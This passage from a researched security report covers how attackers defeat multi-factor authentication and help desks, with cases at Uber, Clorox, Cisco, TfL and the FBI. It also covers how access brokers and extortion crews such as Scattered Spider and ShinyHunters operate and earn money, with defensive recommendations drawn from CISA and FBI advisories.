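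A passkey works the same way, but a phone, laptop or password manager holds the private key. Some services copy passkeys between the owner's devices through a cloud account, and the security of those passkeys also depends on that account.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates common second factors in its fact sheet *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022). The table below summarises the ratings, from strongest to weakest.

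| Second factor | Fake login page | MFA fatigue | SIM swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 login, such as a hardware key, or a smart card | Resistant | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Code from an app or token, or a prompt with number matching | Vulnerable | Resistant | Does not apply |
| Prompt that the user approves with one tap | No separate rating | Vulnerable | Does not apply |
| Code by text message or voice call | Vulnerable | No rating | Vulnerable |

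CISA regards any form of MFA as better than none, but recommends codes sent by text or voice call only as a last resort. It also acknowledges that some older systems don't support FIDO2 and that a large company may be unable to switch all its staff to it at once. Until the switch is complete, attackers can look for the accounts and applications that still accept a weaker method. Cloudflare avoided this problem by requiring hardware keys for every application.

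A hardware key protects the login but not the employee's computer. After an employee entered a code, the fake page in the 2022 campaign began to download AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program. No Cloudflare employee reached that step, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation. An attacker who gained control of a computer could use any session its owner had open, as Lapsus$ did at Okta's support contractor.

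### SIM swapping

A company that sends login codes by text message relies on the phone company to refuse fraudulent SIM swaps. An attacker who gets one receives the employee's texts and no longer needs the employee to enter a code on a fake page. An attacker can also intercept texts without a swap by exploiting flaws in Signaling System 7, a set of protocols that phone networks use to communicate.

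Besides the phone company, an outside delivery service may handle the codes. Okta, which offered its customers login codes by text message, used two such services, one of which was Twilio. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio told Okta on 8 August 2022 that the intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta, and Okta began to favour the other provider. Group-IB cited hijacked accounts on the messaging app Signal as an example of how quickly the attackers moved from one company to others that relied on it.

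Companies can avoid the risk of SIM swapping by replacing text messages with codes from an app, which don't depend on the phone number. Fake login pages can still steal these codes, so a hardware key or passkey is a better replacement. The locks on phone numbers that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended are useful mainly for accounts that offer no alternative to text messages.

### MFA fatigue at Uber

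A company that uses one-tap prompts relies on employees to approve only the logins they started. According to CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a user who receives a flood of prompts might approve one by tapping the wrong button, to make the prompts stop, or because they assume it is legitimate.

Uber lost control of an account in this way in September 2022. The company said in its *Security update* (2022) that malware had infected a contractor's personal device and that the attacker had probably bought the contractor's Uber password on the dark web. Each of the attacker's repeated login attempts sent the contractor a prompt, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

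The attacker used that account to get into several others and gained elevated permissions for tools including Slack and Google's office software. The attacker announced the breach to the whole company on Slack and changed a network setting so that some internal websites displayed a graphic image. Uber said that the attacker had downloaded some Slack messages and had accessed or downloaded invoice information from a tool used by its finance team. The attacker could also open the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws, but Uber said it had fixed every flaw in the reports the attacker could see. Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps, its databases of sensitive customer information or its users' accounts. Uber published these findings four days after it first disclosed the incident, while it was still investigating. It attributed the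 attack to people affiliated with Lapsus$.

Number matching addresses this weakness, because a contractor who receives an unexpected prompt doesn't know what number to type. But CISA calls it an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins. An attacker can still phone the employee, claim to be from IT and read out the number.

CISA also advises companies to investigate every prompt that a user denies. The prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password, so a denial may mean that an attacker has it. At Uber, the prompts that the contractor did not accept were signs that someone else had the password. Locking an account after a few unaccepted prompts could stop this kind of attack without new login devices, but it would sometimes lock out employees who had made a mistake.

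### The calls to Clorox's help desk

A help desk that resets passwords over the phone relies on being able to tell employees from impostors. The US cleaning-products maker Clorox claims that its help desk did not try to check who was calling. Clorox had outsourced the help desk to the technology company Cognizant, which it sued in July 2025 over a cyberattack in August 2023. The following account of the calls is Clorox's allegation, as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

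On 11 August 2023 someone phoned the help desk, posed as a Clorox employee and asked for a new Okta password. The agent never checked who was calling, then or in later calls that day. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, and when the caller claimed not to have a password for that either, the agent reset both. The caller then said the employee's Microsoft MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In the later calls, the help desk reset the MFA and the Okta credentials again and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

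The attacker used this account to study Clorox's network and identify a second employee, who worked in IT security. Two more calls produced MFA resets for that employee's Okta and Microsoft accounts, which gave the attacker privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but had to take its systems offline, stop production and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million, most of it from products it couldn't ship. It has recovered $100 million from insurers.

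The complaint includes three partial transcripts. In one, according to Insurance Journal (2025), the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent replies, "let me provide the password to you". Maxie Reynolds, a security expert with no role in the case, said a fair judgement would require the full transcripts. She added that if the caller really only had to ask, the help desk was negligent and the call was not social engineering.

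Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's security system inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but allowed most of the case to proceed. The ruling did not settle what happened on the calls. Insurance Journal attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, while The Record reports that no group has claimed it.

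Clorox says its rules would have stopped the caller. From January 2023, agents were supposed to send employees to a verification and self-service reset tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the account's username and the name of the employee's manager. After a reset, the agent had to email the employee and the manager. The tool and the emails seem sensible, but the fallback questions were weak because an attacker can often find a manager's name on social media and guess a username from the company's usual pattern.

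Scattered Spider prepares for such questions. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory updated in July 2025 with partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a series of calls. The attackers first find out what steps a help desk requires for a password reset. They then phone employees and the help desk to gather the answers for a particular person, and add details from social media, commercial databases and leaked data before asking for the reset. Personal questions are therefore a poor way to verify a caller. Hanging up and contacting the employee or the manager through details already on file is safer, as long as the caller hasn't recently changed them.

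### Adding a new device

Help-desk impersonation can defeat even a hardware key. Employees lose keys and replace phones, so every company needs a way to register a new device. If the help desk registers an impostor's device, the impostor can log in to the real website with a valid signature. The check on the website's address doesn't prevent this, because the impostor isn't using a fake page. An AI developer that protects its model weights with hardware keys still has to decide how its help desk should respond when a researcher phones to report a missing key.

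In their 2025 update, the FBI and CISA added that Scattered Spider members pose as employees and ask the help desk to transfer the employee's MFA to a device the attackers control. Once inside an account, they also register their own MFA devices. A relayed code works for only one login, but an attacker who uses that login to register a device can log in again later.

The group has also abused a feature that lets a company's single sign-on accept logins from other identity providers, the services that confirm who a user is. Companies use this feature after a merger, for example. The attackers connected a provider they controlled to the victim's single sign-on and could then sign in as any employee, even after the company had changed its passwords. The agencies had not seen the group do this recently, but they included the method in the advisory because the group might still be using it.

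Attackers continued to target single sign-on accounts in 2026. The security company Silent Push reported a campaign against such accounts at more than 100 large companies, by attackers it regards as an alliance of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. They used "live phishing panels", which let an attacker change a fake login page while the victim is using it. Silent Push's *Special Alert* described the group as still active in late June. Silent Push sells protection against such attacks, and the number of targets doesn't show how many companies the attackers got into. Attackers also phoned employees directly in January 2026.

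CISA suggests that companies introduce phishing-resistant logins first for groups such as help-desk staff and system administrators. That makes it harder to steal a help-desk agent's own login, but it doesn't stop the agent from resetting someone else's for an impostor. The 2025 advisory also recommends phishing-resistant MFA, along with training employees to recognise voice phishing and monitoring for suspicious logins. Monitoring matters because a new device's first login may be the only visible sign that the help desk has let in an impostor.

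The most direct remedy is to require employees to use an existing key to register a new one. This extends the Review Board's proposal that companies require a fresh, phishing-resistant login before any sensitive action. It works better if each employee has two keys, since losing one then doesn't require a call to the help desk. After the Authy intrusions, Twilio similarly advised its users to add a backup device and then turn off the setting that allows more devices to be added.

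When an employee has lost every key, the company needs another way to verify their identity. It could ask the employee to come to an office with identification, or have a manager who knows the employee confirm the request on a video call. It could also delay access for a few hours and alert the employee through a separate channel. These checks are slow, and a remote employee might lose a day's work. A company could reserve the strictest checks for people with access to its most valuable systems, but it would also have to apply them to the administrators and help-desk staff who can reset those people's accounts.

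## The access broker and ransomware group that breached Cisco

In May 2022, an intruder registered new login devices at Cisco, the US maker of networking equipment. Eleven weeks later, a ransomware group called Yanluowang listed Cisco on its leak site. Cisco's investigators concluded that the intruder was an initial access broker. Court cases since then have shown how such brokers work with ransomware groups and what they earn.

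### From a personal Google account to Cisco's servers

Cisco Talos (2022), Cisco's threat-research division, traced the breach to an employee's personal Google account. The employee had saved Cisco credentials in Chrome and turned on password syncing, so taking over the Google account also gave the attacker the employee's work password. Talos did not explain how the attacker took over the account.

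The attacker still needed to get past MFA. The employee received repeated login prompts and, over several days, phone calls from people who spoke English in various accents and claimed to work for support organisations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a prompt, which let the attacker into the virtual private network (VPN) that Cisco staff use to reach internal systems from outside. The attacker then registered several new devices for MFA and no longer needed the employee to accept prompts.

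The attacker then gained administrator rights and logged in to many systems, which alerted Cisco's incident response team. The company learned of a possible breach on 24 May, but Talos gave no date for the first login, so outsiders can't tell how long the attacker had gone unnoticed. The attacker moved from the VPN to a set of Citrix servers and then to the domain controllers, which store a Windows network's accounts and check its logins. An intruder with administrator rights on a domain controller can take over almost any account on the network.

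Talos could tell from spelling mistakes in some commands that a person was typing them. The attacker installed remote-control programs and a backdoor, created an administrator account, and later deleted the account and cleared system logs to hide the activity. Talos called this "pre-ransomware activity", the steps that usually come before an attacker encrypts a network, but found no ransomware.

The attacker tried several times to copy data out of the network, but Talos reported that only two sets left it: the contents of one employee's folder on the file-sharing service Box, which Talos described as not sensitive, and employees' authentication data from the domain controllers. Talos didn't describe the authentication data as harmless, and like the hashes stolen from Nvidia, it may have exposed weak passwords. Talos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the systems Cisco uses to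 develop products or sign code, so Cisco seems to have avoided the kind of harm Nvidia suffered when Lapsus$ leaked its signing certificates. These findings come from Cisco's own investigators, and no independent firm has published a check of them.

### Attempts to return

Cisco reset passwords company-wide as soon as it learned of the intrusion. Talos had seen similar methods in its work for customers since 2021 and said that protections developed in those cases helped slow the attacker.

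After Cisco removed the attacker, the attacker tried for weeks to get back in but never did. Most attempts targeted employees who might have changed only one character of their old password, which suggests that the attacker had recovered some of the old passwords, perhaps from the stolen authentication data. The first attempts came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. When those had little success, the attacker switched to home internet addresses, which look more like an employee working remotely. The attacker also registered web addresses that resembled Cisco's, but Cisco acted against them before anyone could use them.

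Talos recommended that companies block unknown devices from registering for MFA and check a device's security before it connects to the VPN. Either measure could have stopped this attacker even after the employee approved the prompt. Talos also recommended teaching employees how real support staff will contact them. That helps, but a later incident at Cisco suggests it isn't enough. In July 2025, a caller tricked a Cisco representative and exported basic profile information from a customer database (Cisco, 2025).

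### The leak-site listing

After losing access, the attacker emailed Cisco executives several times. One email included a screenshot listing the stolen Box files. Talos said the emails contained no specific threats or demands.

Cisco disclosed the breach in August, when Yanluowang published its claim. ITPro's *Cisco Talos confirms data breach after ransomware gang 'forces' incident disclosure* describes a text file on the group's leak site in which the group claimed access to 82 gigabytes of data and listed many non-disclosure agreements. A week earlier, according to The Record's *Cisco confirms May attack by Yanluowang ransomware group* (2022), members of the group had shown the news site BleepingComputer part of what they said were 2.75 gigabytes of stolen files. These also included non-disclosure agreements.

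The two sizes don't necessarily conflict, since an attacker can open far more data than they copy. Nobody outside Cisco has confirmed either figure. It is also unclear whether anyone asked Cisco for money. ITPro cites alleged chats suggesting the criminals held the data to ransom, while Talos mentions only emails that contained no demands.

### Why Talos named a broker

Talos said with "moderate to high confidence" that the attacker was a known initial access broker with ties to Yanluowang, Lapsus$ and UNC2447, a Russia-linked group that steals data and then deploys ransomware. Talos compared the attacker's methods, tools and servers with those in earlier cases. For example, the attacker had named the new administrator account "z", as the same actor had done in intrusions before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The attacker also appeared to have reused servers from previous attacks, although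 the server that controlled the backdoor was new and seemed to have been set up for the Cisco attack.

The tie to Yanluowang was relatively strong, because data this actor had stolen from other companies had already appeared on the group's leak site. The tie to Lapsus$ was weaker because Talos based it on similar methods, and by 2022 many criminals were phoning employees and flooding them with login prompts.

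The lack of ransomware fits a broker who hadn't yet handed over access, but it doesn't prove that the broker had a buyer. Talos hadn't seen ransomware in this actor's earlier intrusions either. Once Cisco had closed off the network, the criminals probably had only the stolen files left to exploit, which would explain why the files ended up on a leak site.

When different criminals carry out different stages of an attack, clues from one stage may not identify the people behind the next. Cisco Talos returned to this problem in 2025 with a method for tracking attackers who work together. It also reported on a broker it calls ToyMaker, who worked with extortion gangs.

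### What brokers sell

Brokers usually get into networks with stolen passwords, phishing, or flaws in internet-facing systems, according to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026). They check that the access works, then offer it for sale on criminal forums, in encrypted chats or through private contacts. A listing may include the victim's location, its estimated revenue and the access rights the buyer will have on the network. Sellers usually leave out the victim's name because another criminal could use it to try to break in without paying.

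*Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, covers 530 sales threads from five forums in the second half of 2025. Remote desktop connections, which let a user control a computer from elsewhere, made up 21.2% of the offers, and VPN access made up 12.8%. Where the seller stated the level of access, 42.9% of offers were for an ordinary account on the company's network and 32.1% were for a domain administrator account, which can control the whole network. The Cisco attacker had reached roughly the domain administrator level.

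Average prices vary enormously with the forums in the sample:

| Sample | Average asking price |
|---|---|
| Dark-web markets, 2025 (Chainalysis, as reported by SANS) | about $671 |
| Three forums, 2024 (Rapid7) | $2,726 |
| The forum RAMP, second half of 2025 (Rapid7) | almost $6,400 |
| Five forums, second half of 2025 (Rapid7) | $113,275 |

Rapid7 calculates that the average price in its sample rose by about 4,055% in a year. But it had added two forums to the sample, and it says that one of them, DarkForums, especially raised the average. DarkForums has fairly open registration, and anyone can ask a high price there without finding a buyer. The average for RAMP, an invitation-only Russian marketplace, is probably a better guide to what serious buyers pay. In Rapid7's 2024 sample, nearly 40% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000.

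According to ZeroFox, the price of access depends mainly on the victim's annual revenue, because buyers expect a larger company to pay a larger ransom. The average victim in RAMP listings had a claimed revenue of about $440 million, and a buyer could get into a company that large for roughly the price of a used car. But sellers estimate revenue from their own online research and may exaggerate it.

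Revenue can't be the only influence on price. On the forum Exploit, the average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year while the average price rose sixfold. The level of access probably accounts for some of the difference. A buyer with administrator rights can skip much of the work that the Cisco attacker did by hand, and is less likely to be caught. Rapid7 says that administrator accounts cost more. It also found no offers for the weakest type of account, which works on a single computer without special rights.

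According to BeInCrypto, Chainalysis found that surges in payments to access brokers precede rises in ransom payments and in victims listed on leak sites by about 30 days. This is a market-wide pattern, and some ransomware attacks involve no broker, so a particular company can't use it to tell how long it has to find an intruder.

### The broker who worked for Yanluowang

The prosecution of Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker who worked with Yanluowang, is much better evidence of what a broker earns than forum listings are. He pleaded guilty to six charges on 25 November 2025, and in March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He also agreed to pay at least $9.2 million in restitution.

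The department says that Volkov facilitated dozens of ransomware attacks, but his own admission was narrower. The plea agreement, quoted in The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group* (2025), names him as the broker for attacks on four numbered victims and "other potential victims". CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks* reports that prosecutors described attacks on seven US businesses, from which the group demanded a total of $24 million. Two of the businesses paid a total of about $1.5 million.

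Volkov may have been the broker who attacked Cisco, but no court has established this. CyberScoop notes that the filings don't name Cisco. The filings date his work with Yanluowang from July 2021 to November 2022, a period that includes the Cisco breach. But Hollingworth (2025) says in *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* that he was the group's broker only until April 2022, a month before Cisco discovered its intruder.

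Accounts of his terms also differ slightly. Hollingworth describes an initial payment of $1,000 in bitcoin plus 15–20% of any ransom. Cyberwarzone's *Russian Initial Access Broker Pleads Guilty in US for Yanluowang Ransomware Attacks* says he first charged a flat $1,000 per network and later took a percentage instead. He received $94,259 (about 19%) of a $500,000 ransom from a Philadelphia company and $162,220 (about 16%) of a $1 million ransom from a Michigan company.

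Flat fees for seven networks would have earned the broker $7,000, whereas his percentage of just two ransoms came to more than $256,000. But he had to trust his partners to report the ransoms honestly, and he earned nothing when victims refused to pay. The percentage also gave him a reason to help with the extortion. According to The Record, he flooded victims' networks with traffic to pressure them into paying.

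The Michigan company negotiated the ransom down from $15 million, according to Briefly's *Russian broker pleads guilty to assisting US cyberattacks*. It is owed more than $7.2 million in restitution. The attack therefore cost it several times what it paid the criminals, so a low ransom is a poor measure of the harm an attack did.

### How operators and affiliates divide the rest

Ransomware operators also take a share of the ransom. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the administrators of the Nefilim ransomware gave an affiliate named Stryzhak access to their software in June 2021 in exchange for 20% of his ransoms. He ran his attacks through an account on their online control panel.

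If a broker had supplied access on Volkov's terms to an affiliate on Stryzhak's, a $500,000 ransom would have given the broker about $94,000, the operator $100,000 and the affiliate about $306,000. This example combines the terms of two groups, and court documents don't show how Yanluowang's other members divided their share. An operator might prefer to recruit affiliates because it can profit from many attacks at once, even though it earns less from each. The affiliates of another operation, Phobos, attacked more than 1,000 organisations and extorted over $39 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Ransomware Administrator Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*.

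A ransomware operator's records can also expose the people who work with it. Stryzhak asked an associate whether he should use a new username on Nefilim's panel in case it "gets hacked into by the feds". In Volkov's case, the FBI obtained a server containing messages from an account called "chubaka.kor" that offered Yanluowang access to companies' networks. The FBI also traced ransom payments to a cryptocurrency account that Volkov had verified with his Russian passport. Investigators found that he had been in contact with LockBit too, so he wasn't tied to a single group.

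In late 2022, someone hacked Yanluowang's leak site and published about 2,700 of the group's internal messages from January to September of that year. The Record reports that the messages confirmed a long-held suspicion that the members were only pretending to be Chinese. Researchers believed that at least one member worked at Russia's defence ministry. Such a job would show that state employees can also belong to criminal groups, but it isn't evidence that the ministry directed this one. The group disbanded after the leak.

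### What a purchase of access is worth

Suppose an affiliate buys access for $6,400, the average price on RAMP, and owes the operator 20% of any ransom. The affiliate's expected income from one attack is the chance that the victim pays multiplied by 80% of the payment. With Chainalysis's figures for 2025, this is 0.28 × $59,556 × 0.8, or about $13,300.

Some purchases of access never lead to a ransom demand, because the victim may remove the intruder first, as Cisco did. The last column shows how many purchases must succeed for the affiliate to recover what it paid for access.

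| Payment figure | Share who pay | Payment | Affiliate's expected income per attack | Share of purchases that must lead to a demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2025 (Chainalysis) | 28% | $59,556 | $13,300 | 48% |
| Median, April–June 2026 (Coveware) | 15% (data theft only) | $150,000 | $18,000 | 36% |
| Average, April–June 2026 (Coveware) | 15% (data theft only) | $1,880,612 | $225,700 | 3% |

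An expected value should normally use the average payment, because a few very large ransoms bring in much of the money. But large payments by law firms pushed Coveware's average up that quarter, so the last row is too optimistic for a typical victim. The 15% rate covers only victims of data theft without encryption, who pay less often than others, so it may be too low for a ransomware attack. The calculation leaves out the affiliate's time, servers and money laundering.

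The price of access probably won't deter an attacker who can reliably turn it into a ransom demand. At the $671 average price that SANS reported, an affiliate would need only about one in 20 purchases to succeed to recover what it spent on access, even using the lowest payment figure. A company gains more by finding intruders early than by making access slightly more expensive.

### Whether brokers look for technology companies

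Published listings show little sign that brokers single out AI or chip companies. In Rapid7's data for late 2025, which had no separate category for AI or chips, government bodies made up 14.2% of the offers, retailers 13.1% and information technology companies 10.8%. Rapid7 suggests that brokers value technology companies as a way to reach those companies' customers.

These shares depend heavily on which forums and sellers the sample includes. A year earlier, finance and information technology had led the list, and Rapid7 attributes the change mainly to the addition of DarkForums, where many sellers offer access to governments. On RAMP, two sellers posted 78.8% of the threads that Rapid7 analysed. The data also exclude private sales. Volkov made his offers to Yanluowang in direct messages, and a broker who got into a famous AI company might well do the same, since a public listing could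 alert the victim.

Some criminals select victims by size and location. Nefilim's administrators preferred companies in the United States, Canada or Australia with annual revenue above $100 million, criteria that the leading AI and chip companies would easily meet. Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026 suggest that criminals as a whole are less selective. Organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees accounted for 75.8% of those cases, and larger organisations for 19.2%. The larger organisations' share rose from the previous quarter, which Coveware attributes partly to chance and partly to groups that choose large victims with sensitive data.

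The attacker may have found the Cisco employee's saved password by luck, but then probably chose to pursue the company, spending days on phone calls, setting up a server for the attack and trying for weeks to get back in. An AI company could face the same persistence after an employee's password turns up in a batch of stolen credentials. Brokers who set prices by revenue might also underprice access to a young AI company whose model weights cost far more to produce than it earns in a year.

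## Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and the network they recruit from

Aleksei Volkov and the ransomware groups he supplied were part of a largely Russian-speaking criminal trade. Many of the people who phone employees and help desks come instead from the Com, a loose, mostly English-speaking online network of young offenders. Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters both draw members from it.

### From SIM swapping to extorting companies

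The Com's members meet in chat groups on Discord and Telegram. Allison Nixon, research director at the security consultancy Unit 221B, describes them as a kind of social network where criminals can start working together immediately (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Someone who falls out with one crew can join another without leaving the chat groups they already use.

Tyler Buchanan, one of the people behind the 2022 phishing campaign that reached Twilio and Cloudflare, started hacking as a teenager in Dundee, Scotland. He was 19 when the scheme began and worked from his parents' home, according to Știrile ProTV's *Mesajul cu care un hacker britanic, de 24 de ani, a reușit*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage. He admitted to a conspiracy that ran from September 2021 to April 2023. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) puts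 the thefts, all from individuals, at more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency.

The group broke into technology companies mainly to rob private individuals. It used the stolen data to find people who owned cryptocurrency, took over their phone numbers through SIM swaps and emptied their accounts. One victim lost $1.67 million in December 2022. The stolen data also included intellectual property, but the money prosecutors counted came from investors' wallets.

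Extorting a company takes much the same skills as SIM swapping. A caller who can persuade a phone company to do a SIM swap can try a similar story on a corporate help desk, and a large company can pay far more than most investors.

Members of the Com also attack each other. In early 2023, rival hackers who wanted Buchanan's cryptocurrency published his name and address. Researchers and journalists reported that someone then assaulted him at home and threatened him with a blowtorch. He apparently fled to Canada for a time.

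### Three names and the people behind them

A security company coined the name Scattered Spider. At a London sentencing hearing in July 2026, prosecutors called it more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, although the two defendants said they had links with it, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026). But the prosecutors' press release, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*, calls it a group believed to be responsible for hundreds of attacks between 2022 and 2025.

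Security companies name clusters of similar break-ins based on what each company can observe, so their names overlap. *The Golden Scale* (Brady, 2025) uses Palo Alto Networks' names, Muddled Libra for Scattered Spider and Bling Libra for ShinyHunters. Okta called the attackers in the 2022 phishing campaign Scatter Swine, while Group-IB called the campaign 0ktapus. Even when two companies' clusters share methods, they may not involve exactly the same people. HeadTopics' *Tyler Buchanan Jailed for Cyber Heist Linked to Scattered Spider Attacks* puts Scattered Spider at about 1,000 young people, mostly British and American. A group that large could plausibly be a loose social network, but not a crew that plans attacks together and divides the ransoms.

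ShinyHunters chose its own name and has used it since about 2020. Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums* (2025) reports that the group sold stolen data on the criminal forums RaidForums and BreachForums and helped run BreachForums. It later began extorting the companies it had stolen from. In 2025 it said that it also handled extortion for other thieves and kept 25–30% of what their victims paid. That would be a larger share than the 20% the Nefilim operators took, even though ShinyHunters supplied no encrypting software.

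The people who use the ShinyHunters name have changed. Most of the early core members were French, and police have since arrested them, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (2026), which compares ShinyHunters to a franchise. Freelancers supply it with stolen credentials in return for a share of the ransoms. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, by the security company Sekoia and Beazley Security, concludes that several distinct clusters now share the name. ShinyHunters resembles an organisation in having a leak site, a fee and public statements, but its membership isn't stable.

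Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared in 2025 as an alliance of people tied to Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$. KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with three administrators, one of them a Jordanian teenager known as Rey. The alliance offered company insiders a share of the ransom in return for access. The security company CrowdStrike fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of its internal systems with the group, but said no one had compromised the systems.

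In October 2025, only weeks after announcing its retirement, the alliance opened a leak site that named 39 organisations whose data it claimed to have taken from their accounts with the software company Salesforce. Brady considers ShinyHunters mainly responsible for those extortion attempts, so the alliance may have been largely ShinyHunters under another name. In November it announced its own ransomware service, ShinySp1d3r. Its members had used other groups' software for years before that.

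The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how hard it can be to attribute an attack to one group. LBC's *TfL cyber-criminals behind 'Britain’s biggest transport hack' jailed for 11 years* links it to Scattered Spider. Help Net Security's *Detained ShinyHunters hacker reportedly helping FBI track down fellow members* (2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that Rey, whom investigators connect with ShinyHunters, was one of the intruders. Both accounts may be right, since members of the two groups were working together by then.

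### Casinos, London's transport network and British retailers

In September 2023, attackers whom researchers identified as Scattered Spider broke into two US casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. At MGM they worked with the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. The attackers, who were young English speakers, were skilled at deceiving staff, and ALPHV supplied encrypting software and experience in extortion. Parts of Las Vegas came to a standstill for days. The attack cost MGM an estimated $100 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Caesars reportedly paid the attackers about $15 million.

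Martin also says that US prosecutors charged Buchanan and four others with the MGM attack. But the conspiracy Buchanan admitted to ended in April 2023, five months before the attack, so his conviction doesn't show who broke into MGM.

Two teenagers, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, attacked Transport for London (TfL) between 31 August and 3 September 2024. They had bought or found stolen employee data on the dark web and tricked the help desk into resetting a password. They worked up to 16 hours a day from their families' homes and gained the highest level of access to TfL's systems. TfL stopped them by disconnecting its network.

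TfL spent £29 million dealing with the damage and says it also lost £10 million in income. All of its more than 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. Prosecutors said the pair worked with others, but the operation still looks much smaller than the one in RAND's description of OC3, which involves ten professionals working for several months. A group can evidently gain full control of a large organisation's network with far fewer resources. However, TfL may have been easier to enter than a well-defended AI developer, and the attackers were not trying to steal particular, closely guarded files.

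In the spring of 2025, attackers hit the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Scattered Spider again reportedly had a ransomware partner, DragonForce. Shelves were empty for weeks, and Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders. In May, Marks & Spencer told investors it expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other measures. Co-op later reported that the attack had cost it £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of the year. The profit figures aren't directly comparable because Marks & Spencer's was an early forecast for a full year.

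### Threats against executives and their families

Besides threatening to publish files, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters threatens executives and their families with violence, floods a company's inboxes with email and overloads its website, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It also tells journalists and regulators about the breach while the victim is still deciding what to do. Several executives have faced "swatting", a false emergency call that sends armed police to the target's address. A court had earlier sentenced Jubair for stalking two young women, one of whom he had tried to swat.

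Nixon advises victims to say they won't pay and then stop replying. She argues that long negotiations encourage the group to increase the harassment. She compares the group's promises to delete stolen files to the sexual blackmail of minors, which other members of the Com practise. In both cases, the blackmailer offers no proof of deletion and has every reason to make further demands.

Nixon says the harassment will end once a victim refuses. She bases this on long experience of the group rather than a count of cases, so an executive whose family has received threats might reasonably want more assurance. But her advice to treat the harassment and the ransom as separate problems seems sound, because a company can protect its staff and involve the police without paying.

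She also thinks that feuds, betrayals and drug use keep Com groups from becoming professional ransom businesses. They can apparently still make a lot of money. The FBI has linked ShinyHunters to attacks on more than 140 organisations since 2025 and at least $70 million in payments, according to TechCentral.ie's *Manhunt continues for ShinyHunters as new arrest made in Jordan*. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the group collected the whole sum in 2026.

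That averages about $500,000 per organisation, but a few victims probably paid most of it. In May 2026 the group put a ransom demand on the login page of Canvas, an online learning platform. It threatened to leak data on 275 million students and staff from nearly 9,000 institutions, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Data Breaches*. Instructure, which makes Canvas, said it had reached an agreement with ShinyHunters. Cybernews' *ShinyHunters says it “never intended or planned to” publish FBI data* mentions a reported ransom of $10 million.

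### The theft of FBI personnel files

In May 2026 the FBI published an advisory about ShinyHunters that urged victims not to pay. The group said the advisory was wrong about how it operated, and set out to break into the FBI. In June it began exploiting a zero-day in PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff and payroll. It told the news site BleepingComputer that the FBI's database had been its original target but that the attempt had failed.

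Oracle soon released a fix. For customers who couldn't install it immediately, Google's security company Mandiant published filtering rules to block the attack. ShinyHunters later bypassed those rules, which exposed customers who had relied on them and never installed the fix.

On 22 September the group claimed to have used a new PeopleSoft zero-day to steal two to three terabytes of data on almost every FBI employee and job applicant. It gave the FBI a week to retract the advisory and asked for no money.

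Outsiders could verify only part of this. A sample that Reuters analysed contained personal details, sensitive job information, and medical and psychiatric records, according to The National's *Jordan says suspected ShinyHunters hacker arrested after FBI data theft claim* (2026). Researchers who saw samples found data on about 5,000 agents, including members of an FBI hacking unit. Reuters later reported that the breach of the FBI's recruitment website had exposed data on more than 5,000 personnel. The FBI employs more than 30,000 people, so the claim that the breach covered almost the entire staff remains unproven.

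The evidence contradicts the claim of a new zero-day. Google found that the group was reusing the flaw from June, and the FBI removed an Accenture contractor over the failure to install the fix. The FBI could probably have prevented this breach by installing that update, which had been available for months.

The group backed down on 28 September. It told Cybernews that it had never planned to publish the files and called the theft "a marketing campaign to protect our business". The statement was self-serving, but the motive is plausible. Victims pay an extortion crew for its promise to keep stolen files private, so an official warning not to pay hurts its income. In February Nixon had described the group as uninterested in a reputation for keeping its word. The attack suggests that at least some members did care about that reputation, although their way of defending it brought much more police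 attention.

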